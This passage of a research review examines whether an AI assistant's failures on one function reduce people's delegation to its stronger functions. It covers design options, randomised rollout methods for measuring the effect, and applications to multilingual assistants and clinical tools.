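Showing people fewer functions may do little to change their overall judgement of an AI system. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users in the US an AI assistant on a copy of a Reddit page. Some saw it summarise a post, while others also saw it suggest topics and check facts. Those who saw all three functions thought the assistant could do more kinds of things. The number of functions had no other significant effect after correction, including on whether people thought the assistant was intelligent, capable, honest or concerned with their interests. The study did not include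 a function that worked badly or measure delegation, so it provides little evidence on whether a separate interface would stop one function's failure from affecting what else people delegate.

More evidence supports making an AI seem less human. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, 73% of participants who worked with the "black box" chose the best arrangement, in which the AI did only the problems that people find hard, compared with 55% of those who worked with the human-like "Morgan". With just 117 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 35 percentage points.

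Of these tests, this one comes closest to showing that a design change makes people delegate more selectively between two kinds of task. But the AI was equally accurate on both kinds, and only human accuracy differed. So the experiment can't show whether a black box would also make people less likely to hold the AI's failure on one task against it on another.

### Withholding a weak function

If users never see an AI fail at B, those failures cannot affect how much they delegate A. In the example at the start of this section, removing the AI's B function would give Maria and Tom the same results as judging task by task, since they would delegate A and do B themselves. But a weak function can still be useful. If the AI were right 70% of the time on B, Tom would average 80% by delegating both tasks, and removing the function would lower his average to 77.5%.

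Some evidence suggests that an AI can help people more by staying silent when it has little to offer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* describes a system by Noti and Chen (2023) that gave advice only when it was likely to help, which could lead to better decisions than always giving advice. That evidence is about decision quality, not spillover between functions. Users might also see a refusal as a failure, so "I can't plan trips" could damage trust in the grammar checker just as a bad itinerary would.

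A less drastic option is conditional delegation, in which people and the AI system work together only within limits agreed in advance. Tasks outside those limits go to a human, according to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025). A company could set such limits so that its staff don't have to rely on a general impression of the assistant when deciding whether to use it for a task. The same review reports that people form more accurate ideas of an AI when they can see where it does and doesn't make errors, which suggests that the limits should be easy to understand. Whether such limits would also prevent spillover is untested.

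### How a deployer could measure spillover

A company whose assistant has a strong function and a weak one could measure spillover when it improves the weak one. It would release the improvement to a random half of its users first, leave the strong function unchanged for everyone, and compare how much the two groups delegate to the strong function. The test wouldn't make the assistant worse for anyone.

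Hiding the weak function from half of the users would be easier, but the results would be harder to interpret. People with fewer functions might open the assistant less often or take longer to get used to it. Either could change how much they delegate to the strong function, even if the weak function's failures had no effect on that.

The analysis should include everyone in both groups, whether or not they used the weak function. People who choose to use it probably differ from those who don't, so comparing only the users would undo the benefit of random assignment. Including everyone makes the measured effect smaller. If 30% of people use the weak function and it lowers their delegation of the strong one by 5 points, the average fall across the group is 1.5 points.

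The company would therefore need a large sample. If each person makes one decision and about half delegate, it would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference, about 1,600 for a 5-point difference, and nearly 10,000 for a 2-point difference. Having each person make several decisions would reduce these numbers, but not proportionally, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

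The company should also measure delegation as a share of all tasks, including those people do without opening the assistant, because people who give up on the assistant no longer appear in its usage log. As in the trivia study by Gor and colleagues, it should distinguish delegating a task before seeing the result from accepting a result after seeing it. It should also record how much people rewrite. Ju and Aral show that such detailed measurement is feasible. Their platform logged every keystroke, message and edit, and people with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people with a human partner.

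The most informative decision is a person's first one about the strong function after using the weak one, because the person has not yet seen new results that could correct their impression. For people who never use the weak function, the company can use their first decision about the strong function after a fixed date, so that everyone remains in the comparison. It could also ask a small random sample of users how accurate they expect the AI to be on each task. Asking everyone could change the behaviour it wants to measure.

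A difference between the groups would show spillover, but not that people were making a mistake. The company can estimate the harm as in the crop experiment, by multiplying the change in delegation by the AI's advantage on the strong task.

### Multilingual assistants

A company that offers an assistant in several languages could face this problem with its bilingual staff. The only direct evidence is the small study in which writers who began in Spanish later used the drafting feature less in English. Biswas and colleagues expect larger effects for languages in which models do worse than in Spanish, but they acknowledge that a more obvious difference in quality might help people judge the assistant separately in each language.

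Benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how large the gap between languages seems to users. Biswas and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English and 84% in Spanish on a broad knowledge test. But they also cite a study of mostly open-source models, two thirds of which failed to define more than half of the Spanish words tested. Those models are several generations old, so the gap in current systems may be much smaller.

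The result for Spanish comes from 32 writers and may not apply more widely. If it does, releasing a poor version in one language could reduce use of a good version in another. The loss would depend on how many people use both. A company with few bilingual users would have little reason to delay the weaker version for this reason, and a delay would leave people who speak only that language without help. A company with many bilingual users could first release the weaker version to a random half of them and compare how much each half uses the assistant in English.

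### Clinical tools

Erlei and colleagues describe a hypothetical radiologist who sees an AI make mistakes on rare illnesses and then relies on it less for common ones, where it would have helped. No clinicians took part in their experiment. If the 11-point fall applied to a tool 5 points more accurate than the radiologist on common illnesses, it would cause between five and six extra errors in every 1,000 common cases.

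The figure may not apply to radiologists, because they usually see the AI's finding and the scan together, whereas the farmers had to delegate without seeing the prediction. Clinicians may also have good reason to doubt the tool's findings on common illnesses if it misses rare ones, since both problems could come from training on scans made on different equipment.

An accurate AI does not always improve its users' decisions. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which high-quality AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight. According to Spitzer and colleagues, information about the context of each case did improve their diagnoses. Neither finding concerns spillover between functions.

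A hospital could test for spillover without putting patients at risk by asking doctors to read archived scans with known diagnoses. A random half of the doctors would first read rare cases on which the AI tool fails, and the other half would first read rare cases on which it succeeds. All the doctors would then read the same common cases with the same AI findings. If those who saw the failures followed the tool less on the common cases, the hospital could check whether this made their diagnoses better or worse.
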